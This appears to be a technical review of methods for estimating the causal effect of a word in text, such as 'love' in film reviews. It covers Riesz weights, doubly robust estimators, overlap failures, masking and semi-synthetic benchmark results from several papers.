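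The alternative is to train a model that outputs the weight directly. This relies on the identity above, a case of the Riesz representation theorem. The theorem applies to quantities that are linear in f, meaning that the value for a sum of two functions is the sum of their values, and continuous, meaning that a small change in f changes the quantity only a little. For any such quantity, there is a single weight α₀ such that the average of α₀ times f equals the quantity for every f with a finite mean square. The average difference between f(X, 1) and f(X, 0) is linear, and it is continuous if propensities stay away from 0 and 1. Bruns-Smith (2026), in *Two Approaches to Direct Estimation of Riesz Representers*, recommends thinking of α₀ as a generalisation of inverse probability weights.

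We would like to choose the α that is closest to α₀ on average:

minimise E[(α₀(Z) − α(Z))²]

This looks impossible, since α₀ is unknown. Multiplying out the square gives

E[α₀(Z)²] − 2 × E[α₀(Z) × α(Z)] + E[α(Z)²]

The first term doesn't depend on α, so we can drop it. The middle term still contains α₀, but the identity holds for any function, including α itself, so

E[α₀(Z) × α(Z)] = E[α(X, 1) − α(X, 0)]

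Substituting this removes the last trace of α₀ and leaves the Riesz loss:

E[−2(α(X, 1) − α(X, 0)) + α(Z)²]

The formula can be computed entirely from the model's outputs on the texts and their edited versions. It contains no probabilities to divide by.

To check it on the example, let a be the weight for warm reviews with "love" and b the weight for warm reviews without it. Their share of the loss is proportional to

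−2(a − b) + 0.4a² + 0.6b²

The loss is smallest where its slopes in a and b are both zero. Solving −2 + 0.8a = 0 gives a = 2.5, and solving 2 + 1.2b = 0 gives b = −1.67. For cold reviews, 0.1 and 0.9 replace 0.4 and 0.6, and the weights are 10 and −1.11. Minimizing the loss recovers all four weights without estimating a propensity.

The lowest possible loss is minus the mean square of the ideal weights, as Bruns-Smith notes, which is −7.64 in the example. Any excess over it is the mean squared error of the learned weights. The minimum is known for artificial data but not for real text. In one version of their artificial comments, Bansal and Sharma assigned the treatment according to a property of the text, then reversed the assignment in 5% of cases. The minimum there is −1/(0.05 × 0.95), or about −21.1, and their best setting reached −17.9 on validation data. Sampling noise makes the comparison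 rough, but the network had evidently learned the ideal weights for the most part.

Learning the weights directly improves the training target, but it doesn't change which weights are ideal. Cold reviews with "love" still need a weight of 10, and a collection with very few of them gives little evidence about that weight. *RieszBoost* (2025), which trains decision trees on the same loss, notes that for the ATE the approach yields the standard doubly robust estimator based on inverse propensities. Bruns-Smith traces the idea of learning such weights directly to a 2008 computer science paper and to methods from 1992 for weighting survey responses.

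### What a bad edit does to both parts

The direct estimate uses the edited texts to compute g(X, 1) − g(X, 0), and the Riesz loss uses them to compute α(X, 1) − α(X, 0).

Suppose masking "love" also makes a quarter of the warm reviews that contained it look cold. Even a perfect model of the labels would then output 0.30 instead of 0.80 for those masked reviews. The measured effect in warm reviews with "love" would average 0.155 instead of 0.03. These reviews are a fifth of the collection, so the direct estimate would be 0.2 × 0.155 + 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.055.

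Minimising the Riesz loss with the faulty edits also distorts the weights, giving −1.5 and −1.22 for warm and cold reviews without "love" instead of −1.67 and −1.11. Using these weights alone also gives an estimate of 0.055. The doubly robust estimate is the same, because the model makes no errors on the original reviews and the correction is therefore zero. Double robustness protects against a bad model or bad weights, but a bad edit shifts the estimates from both by the same amount and so changes the quantity that all three methods estimate.

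Edits that leave a visible trace cause a further problem. In the Riesz loss, the squared term that keeps weights from growing covers only original texts. If a network can distinguish edited texts from originals, for example because only edited texts contain a mask, it can give masked texts ever larger negative weights without increasing the squared term, and the loss falls without limit. Penalizing the network's parameters and keeping its design simple limit this problem but don't remove its cause. The problem may be one reason why Frees and Pollack's estimates left the possible range of −1 to 1 when they let the encoder adapt during training. Swapping "Treated" for "Untreated", as Bansal and Sharma do in their artificial data, avoids the problem because every edited text has the form of an original.

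Estimating propensities also requires editing the text. A classifier that predicts whether "love" is present must be given the text with the word hidden, and replacing the word with a mask would reveal that it was there.

### A network with two heads

Both pairs of researchers use one network to learn g and α. A shared encoder, such as BERT or DistilBERT, turns each text into a list of numbers, which is passed to two small output layers called heads. The first head outputs g, the probability of a positive label, and the second outputs α, the weight. Each head is typically linear, meaning it computes a weighted sum of the numbers, and the first head then converts its sum into a probability. Both versions of every text pass through the network because the loss requires α for each version.

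The design comes from RieszNet, by Chernozhukov and colleagues, who justify the sharing with a short proof. The true effect is E[α₀ × Y], and it doesn't change if we replace Y with its average among texts with the same weight. A model of the labels therefore needs only the features that determine the weight. In the example, the four weights distinguish the four groups of reviews, so a model given the weight would need no other information about tone or the word. Features that influence the label but are unrelated to the presence of "love" may improve the predictions, but they aren't needed to remove confounding.

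They tested the design on 100 artificial datasets, each with 747 children, based on a trial of home visits and clinic care for premature infants. The doubly robust estimate had a root mean squared error of 0.147 with shared layers and 0.411 with two separate networks. When they trained the shared layers on the Riesz loss alone and then froze them, the error was 1.221. Frees and Pollack also found that two separate encoders gave inaccurate effects, and suspect this was because the heads used different features. Their test is less clear because they froze the encoder for the weights and let the other one adapt.

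The doubly robust estimate needs only one of its two heads to be right, but heads that share an encoder are likely to fail together, a drawback the proof doesn't cover. If the encoder gets a review's tone right only 80% of the time, both heads receive the same errors. Even if each head makes the best possible use of what it receives, the doubly robust estimate is 0.17, the same as the direct estimate.

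*CausalSent*, the system of Frees and Pollack, trains its network on a weighted sum of four losses:

L = λ₁ × L_label + λ₂ × L_Riesz + λ₃ × L_size + λ₄ × L_effect

- L_label = −E[Y × ln g(Z) + (1 − Y) × ln(1 − g(Z))], which rewards accurate predictions of the label.
- L_Riesz is the Riesz loss.
- L_size is the sum of the absolute values of all parameters that training can change.
- L_effect = E[(g(X, 1) − g(X, 0) − τ̂)²], where τ̂ is the estimated effect.

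The last term, L_effect, keeps the classifier's response to a word close to the word's estimated effect. Because it compares every text with the average effect, it also pushes the word towards having the same effect in every text. This is a questionable goal for "love", whose effect Frees and Pollack describe as varying greatly with context. The term is also somewhat circular, since τ̂ depends on g. For their "love" estimate, they set the coefficients of L_label and L_Riesz to 1, tried 0, 0.01 and 0.1 for L_effect, and alternated between fitting the label and fitting the weights from one pass through the data to the next.

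They obtained their best results with a frozen encoder and linear heads, so the two heads share no trainable parameters. Apart from L_effect, training then amounts to fitting two separate linear models to the same fixed features, which rules out the benefit that Chernozhukov and colleagues found in learning the features jointly. The weights could even be computed without gradual training, because Bruns-Smith gives an exact formula for the minimum of the Riesz loss when the model is linear.

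RieszNet also replaces g with g + ε × α, choosing the ε that best fits the labels, with no penalty on its size. At the best ε, the weighted errors average zero, so the direct estimate from the adjusted model is already doubly robust. For the model that ignores tone, ε is the correction divided by the mean square of the weights, −0.20/7.64 = −0.026. The adjusted model's direct estimate is then 0.23 − 0.026 × 7.64, or 0.03. *CausalSent* omits this adjustment and instead adds the correction after the predictions.

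### Cross-fitting

The correction relies on the model's errors, and a large network can memorise the labels of its training texts until it makes almost no errors on them. If a network has memorised the labels of all 2,000 reviews but its output still changes by 0.23 on average after an edit, its errors on those reviews are zero. The correction is then also zero, even with perfect weights, and the estimate remains 0.23.

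Cross-fitting prevents bias from overfitting. Lin and colleagues divide the texts into five parts, train on four, and compute the estimate on the fifth, repeating this until they have used every part for estimation. Bansal and Sharma compute their estimates on held-out data, which serves the same purpose. Frees and Pollack leave cross-fitting to future work but acknowledge that it should reduce this bias. The omission probably matters less than it would with a fully trainable network, because their frozen encoder and linear heads leave less room for memorising.

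Evidence on how much cross-fitting helps comes from research on data other than text. Chernozhukov and colleagues estimated the effect of petrol prices on demand in artificial data, using random forests instead of a neural network. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 95% of the time with cross-fitting and 84% of the time without it. The typical size of the error was nearly the same, so cross-fitting mainly made the confidence intervals more accurate. They also mention that earlier researchers had found that cross-fitting made a neural network's estimates worse.

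### Which comments get high weights

Bansal and Sharma show eight comments from Civil Comments with the weights their network learned for "kill". The table describes each comment and gives their judgement of how likely "kill" was in that context.

| Subject of the comment | Contains "kill" | "Kill" likely in such surroundings | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists who died in combat | yes | yes | 1.69 |
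| Violence between Arab groups | yes | yes | 1.87 |
| A stated wish to kill for Islamic State | yes | no | 6.13 |
| Who is responsible for the deaths of women | yes | no | 6.14 |
| The race of police officers who shoot people | no | yes | −3.75 |
| Terrorists who drive into crowds | no | yes | −4.53 |
| Irritation with a woman in the news | no | no | −0.56 |
| Donations to charity | no | no | −0.82 |

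The weights follow the same pattern as in the film-review example. Comments containing "kill" get positive weights, which are small where the word is expected, as with "love" in warm reviews, and large where it isn't. Among comments without the word, those about violent subjects get the largest negative weights, because "kill" is usually present in such comments. They are the most useful for comparison because they show how people judge violent language that doesn't include "kill".

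Weights of 1.69 and 6.13 correspond to propensities of 0.59 and 0.16. For a comment without the word, a weight of −4.53 corresponds to a propensity of 0.78. These propensities are high for such a rare word because Bansal and Sharma discarded most of the comments without it. To strengthen the confounding, they also kept only 5% of the comments that contained "kill" but lacked a property that a small toxicity classifier had picked out.

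The last two weights, −0.56 and −0.82, don't correspond to any propensity. Since 1 − e(X) is at most 1, the ideal weight for a text without the word must be −1 or lower. Such errors are expected when a network learns weights without first estimating probabilities, and the doubly robust estimate can still be accurate despite them if the model of the labels is good.

The two highest weights are harder to explain. Bansal and Sharma treat the comments that received them as examples of "kill" in non-violent contexts, but one of these comments is about Islamic State, as is part of a comment that received a weight of only 1.87. A person who read these two comments with "kill" hidden would probably expect violence in both. Keith and colleagues recommend this kind of check because people can read a text and judge whether it was likely to contain the treatment, which is seldom possible with other kinds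 of data. A researcher could hide "kill" in a few hundred comments, ask readers how likely the word was in each, and compare their answers with the network's weights.

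## What happens when few texts are comparable?

Weighting can remove confounding only if similar texts occur both with and without the word. In the invented collection of warm and cold reviews, the 100 cold reviews containing "love" were enough because tone was the only confounder. Real reviews differ in thousands of ways, and the more of these a model adjusts for, the fewer reviews count as similar.

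### How the rest of a text gives the word away

Suppose half of all reviews contain "love", and each of many independent features, such as a mention of a wedding, occurs in 55% of the reviews with "love" and 45% of the others. One such feature raises the propensity only from 0.50 to 0.55, but many together can push it close to 0 or 1. With 10 features, every review has a propensity between 0.1 and 0.9. With 100 features, about half of the reviews do, and with 400, only about 7% do. The features of real texts are far from independent, so propensities become extreme more slowly as features are added, but a long review has so many features that its propensity can still be extreme.

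Many statistical methods need strict overlap, meaning every propensity lies between some fixed η and 1 − η. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) derives a limit on how far the average features of treated and untreated units can differ if strict overlap holds. The limit tightens as the number of features grows, so with very many features the two groups must be almost balanced on average. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes the result as a tension between overlap and the assumption of no unmeasured confounding.

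Frees and Pollack believe that the IMDb reviews have no overlap as raw text and perhaps a little after an encoder compresses them. They add that *CausalSent* gives good estimates anyway, but their evidence comes from tests in which they assigned words such as "asparagus" to reviews at random. Each word therefore had the same propensity in every review, one half in the main tests, so overlap was ideal.

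### The cost in precision

Bansal and Sharma set the overlap of their artificial comments directly, through the random share e of comments whose treatment they reverse. The propensity is 1 − e for comments with the property that normally brings the treatment and e for the rest. The ideal weight is 1/(1 − e) in size for a comment they left alone and 1/e for a reversed one. The mean squared weight is therefore

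(1 − e) × 1/(1 − e)² + e × 1/e² = 1/(e × (1 − e))

If the model of the labels is right, the standard error of the doubly robust estimate is roughly

√(residual variance × mean squared weight / number of texts)

The residual variance is the variation in labels that the model cannot predict. A yes-or-no label with a 72% chance of being positive has a variance of about 0.2. The table uses that variance and 2,000 texts, the size of Bansal and Sharma's test set.

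| Share reversed | Mean squared weight | Reversed texts | Weight of each | Shift from changing one such label | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 101 | 20 | 100 | 5 points | 0.10 |
| 5% | 21 | 100 | 20 | 1 point | 0.05 |
| 10% | 11 | 200 | 10 | 0.5 points | 0.03 |

At 1%, the estimate depends almost entirely on the labels of 20 comments, and the 95% interval is about ±20 percentage points. Measuring an effect to within one point would take about 800,000 texts at 1% and 90,000 at 10%. These figures assume perfect weights. The direct estimate varies less because it uses no weights, but it relies on the model's extrapolations where comparable texts are missing.

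Learned weights also get worse as overlap falls. With 5% reversed, the best Riesz loss that Bansal and Sharma reached was fairly close to its minimum, which is minus the mean squared weight. The same was true at 10% (−9.9 against about −11), but at 1% the best loss was −68.7 against a minimum of about −101. The network therefore missed about a third of the mean squared weight there, although a sample with so few reversed texts makes that figure rough. (One setting in their results has a loss of −61.4 at 10% and −9.7 at 1%. The two are probably swapped, since −61.4 is far below the minimum at 10%.)

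The effect on the treated (ATT) is easier to estimate than the ATE when a word is rare. Lin and colleagues note that the ATT requires only that no propensity reaches 1, whereas the ATE also requires that none reaches 0. If a word occurs in 3% of texts, a text that contains it despite having only a 0.1% chance of doing so gets a weight of 1,000 in the ATE but only 1/0.03, or about 33, in the ATT. The ATT does not help with "the two of them fall in", where the propensity is close to 1 and there are hardly any comparable texts without "love".

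### Adjusting for two predictions instead of the whole text

Overlap fails completely if the input to the model that adjusts for confounding includes the treatment word. Given the full text, the probability that it contains "love" is either 0 or 1. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (Gui and Veitch, 2022) calls such a violation apparent because most of what predicts the treatment may be unrelated to the outcome and can be discarded. Their method has three steps.

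1. Train DistilBERT to predict the outcome, with one head for treated texts and another for untreated ones. Each text then has two predictions, g(X, 1) and g(X, 0).
2. Estimate the propensity from these two numbers alone.
3. Put the predictions and the propensity into the doubly robust formula for the effect on the treated.

In the example with warm and cold reviews, a perfect model would predict 0.83 and 0.80 for every warm review, and 0.33 and 0.30 for every cold one. Grouping reviews by their pair of predictions separates the warm reviews, with a propensity of 0.4, from the cold ones, with a propensity of 0.1. Wording that makes "love" more likely but doesn't affect the label leaves both predictions unchanged, so the adjustment doesn't include it.

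Gui and Veitch tested the method on 10,685 Amazon music reviews, treating five-star reviews as treated and one- or two-star reviews as untreated. They simulated the outcomes so that the true effect was 0 or 1, and used whether the product was a CD as the confounder. Across eight settings, the average bias of their estimate ranged from 0.002 to 0.114, compared with 0.076 to 0.563 for the direct estimate. Their estimate was less biased in seven of the eight. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 57% to 87% of the time. Intervals around the direct estimate almost never contained it, because they ignored the uncertainty in the fitted model. Gui and Veitch suspect that their own intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time because the first-step predictions were still too inaccurate.

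### Hiding the treatment words

DistilBERT still reads the treatment words in the first step. If its predictions differ systematically between texts with the word and texts without it, even slightly, the pair of predictions can reveal the treatment. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, prove that overlap must then be poor. Let R be the lowest error rate with which any classifier could predict the treatment from a given representation of the text. For any margin α below one half,

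share of texts with a propensity between α and 1 − α ≤ R/α

The bound holds because the best guess about the treatment of a text with propensity e is wrong with probability e or 1 − e, whichever is smaller. For a text between the margins, that probability is at least α. If such texts made up more than R/α of the collection, the overall error rate would exceed R.

This gives researchers a simple check. If a classifier predicts from the representation whether a new text contains "love" and is wrong only 1% of the time, at most 10% of the texts have propensities between 0.1 and 0.9. A high error rate doesn't show that many texts are in that range, because a better classifier might exist. Rare words always fail the check, because a classifier that always answers "no" is seldom wrong about them. For a word that occurs in 3% of comments, its error rate is 3%, so at most 30% of the comments have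 propensities in that range.

The remedy in *The Confounder Trap* is to remove the treatment words before the model learns its representation. Suppose the true confounders, such as the type of product, give propensities between α and 1 − α, and the remaining text carries no further information about the treatment once we know the confounders. The propensity given the remaining text is then an average of the propensities given the confounders, so it also lies between α and 1 − α. Deleting the words therefore preserves overlap.

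The second condition is plausible for models that only count words, because deleting a word leaves no gap for them to detect. It often fails in ordinary prose, where deletion can leave an obvious gap, such as the missing verb in "I the photography". Neubrander and colleagues therefore use deletion only with topic models, which summarise a text by the subjects its words suggest. In 1,000 simulations with such a model, nearly every text had a propensity below 0.1 or above 0.9 when the treatment words were included, compared with 1.7% when they were deleted. Deleting the words also reduced the root mean squared error of the doubly robust estimate from 0.08 to 0.05, for a true effect of 0.5.

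For DistilBERT, Neubrander and colleagues mask the treatment words in both treated and untreated texts, so that the encoder learns only from the rest of the text. The masked text represents X, and the outcome head receives the treatment as a separate input. Masking creates counterfactual texts under the prepend-and-mask rule, but not here.

The method adds a penalty that grows when a text's estimated propensity falls below 0.1 or rises above 0.9, and adjusts the penalty's strength during training so that about 90% of texts stay within those limits. After training, it runs the network on the original, unmasked texts to compute the direct estimate.

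Their main test used about 13,500 texts made from Amazon reviews of health and personal-care products. The treatment was whether the sentiment words in a text were all positive or all negative. The outcomes were artificial and depended on the treatment and on topics found in the masked text, such as dental care. For each setting, the table gives the root mean squared error and the share of texts with propensities between 0.1 and 0.9, over 100 simulations. The second row gives the best result from three versions of Gui and Veitch's method.

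| Method | Propensity from 0.1 to 0.9 | Yes-or-no outcome, weak confounding | Yes-or-no outcome, strong confounding | Numerical outcome, weak confounding | Numerical outcome, strong confounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | – | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 1.06 |
| Gui and Veitch, words visible | 2–6% | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Penalty only, words visible | 76–91% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
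| Masking only | 16–27% | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Masking and penalty | 87–98% | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

Masking clearly reduced the error for yes-or-no outcomes. For numerical outcomes, the advantage over Gui and Veitch's method was small or absent.

The share of usable propensities is a poor guide to accuracy here. Masking alone raised it from 2–6% to only 16–27%, while the full method, which adds a penalty, raised it to 87–98%. Yet the errors from masking alone were as low as those of the full method or lower in three of the four settings. The penalty can pull estimated propensities towards the middle without making any two texts more alike. Better evidence for masking is that none of its propensities were exactly 0 or 1, compared with at least 85% for Gui and Veitch's method. Even this comparison may overstate the benefit, because Neubrander and colleagues estimated the propensities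 for Gui and Veitch's method with a random forest, which often returns exactly 0 or 1, whereas Gui and Veitch had used a smoother method.

### When the mask gives the word away

Masks can also reveal the treatment. Neubrander and colleagues prove this with an example in which one fair coin decides whether a text is treated and another decides the rest of its content. Every treated text contains exactly one treatment word, and untreated texts contain none. An encoder trained on the masked texts learns to react to masks but learns nothing about the treatment words they replace. If it is then applied to masked texts, the presence of a mask reveals the treatment, and every propensity is 0 or 1. If it is applied to the original texts, it ignores the treatment words, and every propensity is one half.

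This is why they train on masked texts and compute the estimate on the originals. They report that masked texts gave larger errors in three of four settings. The exception is probably a mistake, because both figures they list for masked texts with yes-or-no outcomes are identical to figures they give elsewhere for original texts with a fixed penalty. Their separate results for masked texts show larger errors in all four settings, for example 0.25 compared with 0.14 for numerical outcomes with weak confounding.

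In the Amazon test, treated and untreated texts both contained sentiment words, so both had masks. A study of whether "love" is present is much closer to the example in the proof because only the reviews with "love" would have a mask. To hide "love" from an adjustment model, a researcher could also mask a random word in each of the other reviews, ideally another verb. The mask's position and the surrounding grammar would still give some clues about which reviews had contained "love".

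### Runaway weights under the prepend-and-mask rule

Visible edits also allow the Riesz loss to fall without limit, because its squared term covers only the original texts. The consequences of this are inferred from the formulas, and neither *The Confounder Trap* nor *CausalSent* draws them.

An original review with "love" contributes −2α + α² to the loss through its own weight α, and this contribution is lowest at α = 1. An original review without the word contributes 2α + α², which is lowest at α = −1. A masked version contributes only 2α and a prepended version only −2α, and neither expression has a minimum.

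This is usually harmless, because edited texts resemble the originals and a network has to give similar texts similar weights. But a network flexible enough to recognise every edited text by its mask or out-of-place first word could give the edited texts enormous weights and every original a weight of 1 or −1.

Those two weights don't depend on the rest of the review, so they cannot correct for it. In the example with warm and cold reviews, the doubly robust estimate from a model that ignores tone would stay at 0.23 instead of 0.03. This estimate would look reasonable, and the only sign of the problem would be a Riesz loss that kept falling.

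Very large weights could also explain why Frees and Pollack's estimates fell outside the range from −1 to 1 when they trained the encoder, regardless of how they unfroze its layers. The direct estimate always stays within that range because it averages differences between two probabilities, so the excess must come from the correction, which multiplies the model's errors by the weights. No error can be larger than 1, so a large excess requires large weights.

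The masked texts alone don't explain this, because the correction uses only the weights of original texts. The masked texts' runaway weights would have to affect the originals' weights too. A review and its masked version differ by a single token, so a training step that lowers the weight of one will tend to lower the weight of the other. The squared term counteracts this for the original, but training on the masked version keeps pushing the weight down. With "asparagus", the masked texts are probably the cause, since the prepended ones look just like the treated originals.

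Two observations fit this account. First, the estimates stayed within range when the encoder was frozen and the heads were linear. The weight is then a weighted sum of a fixed list of features, and the squared term restrains every combination of features that varies among the original texts. A mask could drive the loss down without limit only by changing the features in a way that the original texts don't vary. Second, Bansal and Sharma, who avoid visible edits by swapping "Treated" for "Untreated", trained their whole encoder, yet their best losses stayed above the theoretical minimum at every level of overlap. Their encoder's learning rate was also only a fifth as high, which may be part of the reason.

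A researcher could easily test this explanation by recording the average weight of masked texts and of original texts after each pass through the data. If the explanation is right, the weights of the masked texts should grow out of control first. In tests with an artificial word, putting a mask in front of every untreated original would turn the edit into a swap and should prevent the problem.

### Other ways to discard treatment information

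*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* removes treatment information from a text's numerical representation after the encoder has produced it. The procedure, called residualization, measures how strongly each text expresses the treatment, uses that measurement to predict the representation, and subtracts the prediction. The paper develops it for experiments in which a language model generates the texts and researchers randomly assign them to readers. In the paper's simulations, residualization gave better estimates than adjusting for the full representation.

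With existing texts, removing the information that predicts the treatment can also remove the confounding information, because a confounder predicts the treatment by definition. Suppose we score warm reviews 1 and cold reviews 0, and the average is 0.8 among reviews with "love" and 0.4 among the others. If we subtract each group's average from its scores, both groups average zero, and a linear adjustment for what remains leaves the raw difference of 0.23 in the classifier's output unchanged. In Neubrander and colleagues' topic-model simulations, a related method that erases every linear trace of the treatment did no better than making no adjustment.

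Zhang and Cai (2025), in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, keep a small set of words and drop the rest. They study treatments outside the text, such as intravenous fluids for patients at risk of sepsis, and take the confounders from clinical notes. In one simulation, overlap was good and treatment depended on a single hidden factor. They gave the propensity model many features that only reflected this factor. As they added features, more of the estimated propensities fell below 0.03 or above 0.97. If the features have no other link to the treatment, the true propensities given the features are averages of those given the hidden factor, as in the argument about deletion, so they cannot be more extreme. The extreme estimates must therefore come from estimation error, which using fewer words reduces.

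To choose the words, Zhang and Cai predict the treatment and the outcome from a candidate set and test whether the two models' errors are independent. If the errors are related, the set has probably missed a confounder, but independence doesn't prove that the set is complete. Studying the effect of "love" would also require excluding "love" itself from the candidates.

### Fidelity against overlap

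All these methods keep part of the text and discard the rest, and a researcher has to decide how much to keep. Lin and colleagues offer two measures for this:

σ² = E[(Y − g(Z))²]

ν² = E[α(Z)²]

σ², called fidelity, is the model's mean squared error on the labels, and ν², called overlap, is the mean squared weight. Lower values of both are better, despite their names. A richer representation usually lowers σ² and raises ν². In the example with warm and cold reviews, adjusting for tone lowers σ² from 0.24 to 0.18 and raises ν² from 5.3 to 7.6.

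The two measures limit the bias caused by whatever the representation leaves out:

|bias| ≤ σ × ν × C_Y × C_D

C_Y measures how much the omitted information would help to predict the labels, and C_D measures how much it would change the weights. Both are zero if the information adds nothing. The researcher has to assume values for both, because neither can be estimated from the data. The robustness value, which is the size of the estimate divided by σν, is how large C_Y × C_D must be before the true effect could have the opposite sign.

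For the correct estimate of 0.03 in the example, σν is about 1.18 and the robustness value is 0.025. If C_Y and C_D were both 0.16, their product would be just large enough for the true effect to be zero. An effect of a few percentage points is therefore fragile even when overlap is good. With the weights for a 1% share reversed and a residual variance of 0.2, σν is 4.5, and the robustness value of the same effect falls to 0.007.

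Lin and colleagues suggest using the robustness value to balance fidelity and overlap, but it isn't enough on its own to choose between representations. The estimate that ignores tone is 0.23, and its robustness value is 0.20, eight times that of the correct estimate. The robustness value is higher because confounding has inflated the estimate, and reversing the sign of a larger estimate takes more omitted information. The value is useful only when compared with how much information the representation has plausibly left out.

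Lin and colleagues estimated the effects of word categories, such as internet slang, on artificial outcomes for Amazon reviews, adjusting for two to nine other categories. As they adjusted for more categories, fidelity improved and overlap worsened, but the estimates came closer to the true effects. The gain in fidelity mattered more because overlap was never a serious problem in those data.

Lin and colleagues also compared ways of representing Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, for which a clinical trial provided the true difference. MPNet, one of the sentence encoders, had a far larger ν² than any other representation, while BERT and RoBERTa, whose representations are just as long, had much better overlap. The length of a representation therefore doesn't reliably predict its overlap. Compressing the MPNet and RoBERTa representations to 200 numbers improved overlap with little loss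 of fidelity, and moved both estimates inside the trial's confidence interval. A few representations had a negative estimated ν², which is impossible for a mean square. They attribute this to noise, but warn that it can also indicate a severe failure of overlap.

To judge how much omitted information would matter, the researchers left out categories that were probably relevant, such as exercise, and recomputed the bound for one of the best representations. They then masked the drug names, body weights and words such as "gain" and "loss" in the posts. The lowest effect compatible with losing that much information was still positive. However, this bound accounts only for bias, and the 95% confidence interval of every estimate included zero.

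## How well do the estimators recover a known effect?

Nobody knows the true effect of "love" on people's labels, so researchers test their estimators on semi-synthetic data, which combines real texts with an artificial treatment or artificial labels so that the treatment has a known effect. An estimator passes if it recovers that effect, but passing matters only if the test is as hard as estimating an effect in real text.

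### A treatment that depends on the comment

Bansal and Sharma built their test from Civil Comments.

1. Take a sample in which half of the comments are toxic. Y is the original label.
2. Train DistilBERT briefly to predict Y. Its yes-or-no verdict, W, agrees with Y for about 78% of comments.
3. Set the treatment T equal to W, then reverse it in a random 1%, 5% or 10% of comments.
4. Draw a new label, which is 1 with probability (1 − τ)Y + τT, where τ is the planted effect.
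5. Put "Treated" or "Untreated" in front of the comment.

If a comment was originally toxic, its new label is 1 with probability 1 when treated and 1 − τ when untreated. If it was harmless, these probabilities are τ and 0. The true effect is therefore τ for every comment, so the ATE and the ATT are also τ.

The test contains strong confounding because the treated comments are mostly the ones that DistilBERT judged toxic. If its mistakes are equally common in both directions, 78% of the comments with W = 1 are toxic, compared with 22% of the others, a gap of 0.56. Reversing a share e of the assignments narrows the gap, and so do the new labels:

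difference in means = τ + (1 − τ) × 0.56 × (1 − 2e)

With a planted effect of 10 percentage points and 5% reversed, comparing treated and untreated comments directly would give an estimate of about 55 points. Across all settings, this raw difference would be 22 to 49 points too high.

Bansal and Sharma trained each model on 7,000 comments and tested it on 2,000, using three random seeds. The next table gives the errors, in percentage points, for the direct estimate and for the doubly robust estimates with propensity weights and with Riesz weights.

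| Planted effect | Reversed | DistilBERT, direct | DistilBERT, propensity | DistilBERT, Riesz | BERT, direct | BERT, propensity | BERT, Riesz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 15.2 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 8.5 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 5% | 5.9 | 9.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 9.8 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.5 | 6.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.9 |
| 30 | 1% | 18.8 | 23.5 | 16.5 | 22.1 | 29.0 | 0.6 |
| 30 | 5% | 13.9 | 20.5 | 0.2 | 4.4 | 23.6 | 2.9 |
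| 30 | 10% | 5.9 | 10.2 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 9.6 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 1% | 17.0 | 61.9 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 47.3 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 5% | 11.1 | 36.1 | 1.5 | 17.4 | 31.4 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 10% | 7.5 | 17.1 | 2.7 | 11.6 | 13.2 | 0.1 |

Riesz weights gave a smaller error than the direct estimate in 16 of the 18 settings. With at least 5% reversed, their error never exceeded 3 points. This is good evidence that the correction can remove confounding when overlap is reasonable.

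Propensity weights did worse than the direct estimate in 17 of the 18 settings. In four of them, the error was larger than that of the raw difference calculated above. Bansal and Sharma attribute this to high variance, but the runs often gave similar results. For example, the DistilBERT error of 20.5 has a reported spread of only 0.45. Unless all three runs shared an unlucky sample, such an error is systematic, perhaps because the network estimated the propensities badly.

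The results at 1% are hard to interpret because the standard error of one estimate would be about 10 points even with perfect weights. BERT's errors of 0.6 and 1.4 must therefore be partly due to luck, and its large advantage over DistilBERT may be too.

### Spreads that are too large

Bansal and Sharma describe these figures as mean absolute errors over three seeds, but some have too large a spread for that to be possible. If three absolute errors have a mean of m, their standard deviation is at most √3 × m, or about 1.7m, and their standard error is at most m. They reach these limits when one error is 3m and the other two are zero.

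Six of the 54 entries break this limit, four of them for Riesz weights. For BERT with a planted effect of 30 points and 1% reversed, the entry is 0.62 ± 5.31. For DistilBERT with the same effect and 5% reversed, it is 0.21 ± 1.89.

The most likely explanation is that the table reports the error of the mean, with the three estimates averaged before the planted effect was subtracted. Estimates that are too high then cancel those that are too low. If so, the individual runs behind the entry of 0.62 were off by at least 3.5 points on average, and the smallest errors in the table make a single run look more accurate than it was.

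### Random assignment in *CausalSent*

Frees and Pollack wanted a test that did not change the distribution of the reviews. They also wanted to plant negative effects, because some of their early models could recover effects of only one sign. They used the following procedure for IMDb.

1. Choose a random half of the reviews to treat.
2. Put an artificial word such as "asparagus" in front of each treated review, and delete the word from any untreated review that contains it.
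3. Calculate the share of positive labels in each half and subtract.
4. Flip randomly chosen labels until the difference equals the target.

With 20,000 reviews, each half has 10,000, and the initial difference is close to zero. To plant an effect of 50 points, one could change 2,500 negative labels to positive in the treated half and 2,500 positive labels to negative in the other. The shares of positive reviews would then be 75% and 25%. (The flips also act as label noise.)

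The experiments compared a linear head for predicting the label with a fully connected one, which has extra layers that can combine the encoder's features in more complicated ways. They also compared joint training, which fits the labels and the weights at the same time, with training that alternates between the two. The encoder was frozen throughout. The table shows the average estimates in percentage points, with the mean absolute error for the linear heads in brackets.

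| Planted effect | Joint, linear | Joint, fully connected | Alternating, linear | Alternating, fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | −47.4 (5.5) | −7.4 | −38.7 (11.3) | 9.9 |
| −25 | −27.4 (2.4) | −5.5 | −31.9 (6.9) | 24.6 |
| 25 | 27.1 (4.9) | −1.2 | 20.0 (5.0) | 63.3 |
| 50 | 46.5 (11.2) | 3.0 | 37.5 (12.5) | 51.2 |

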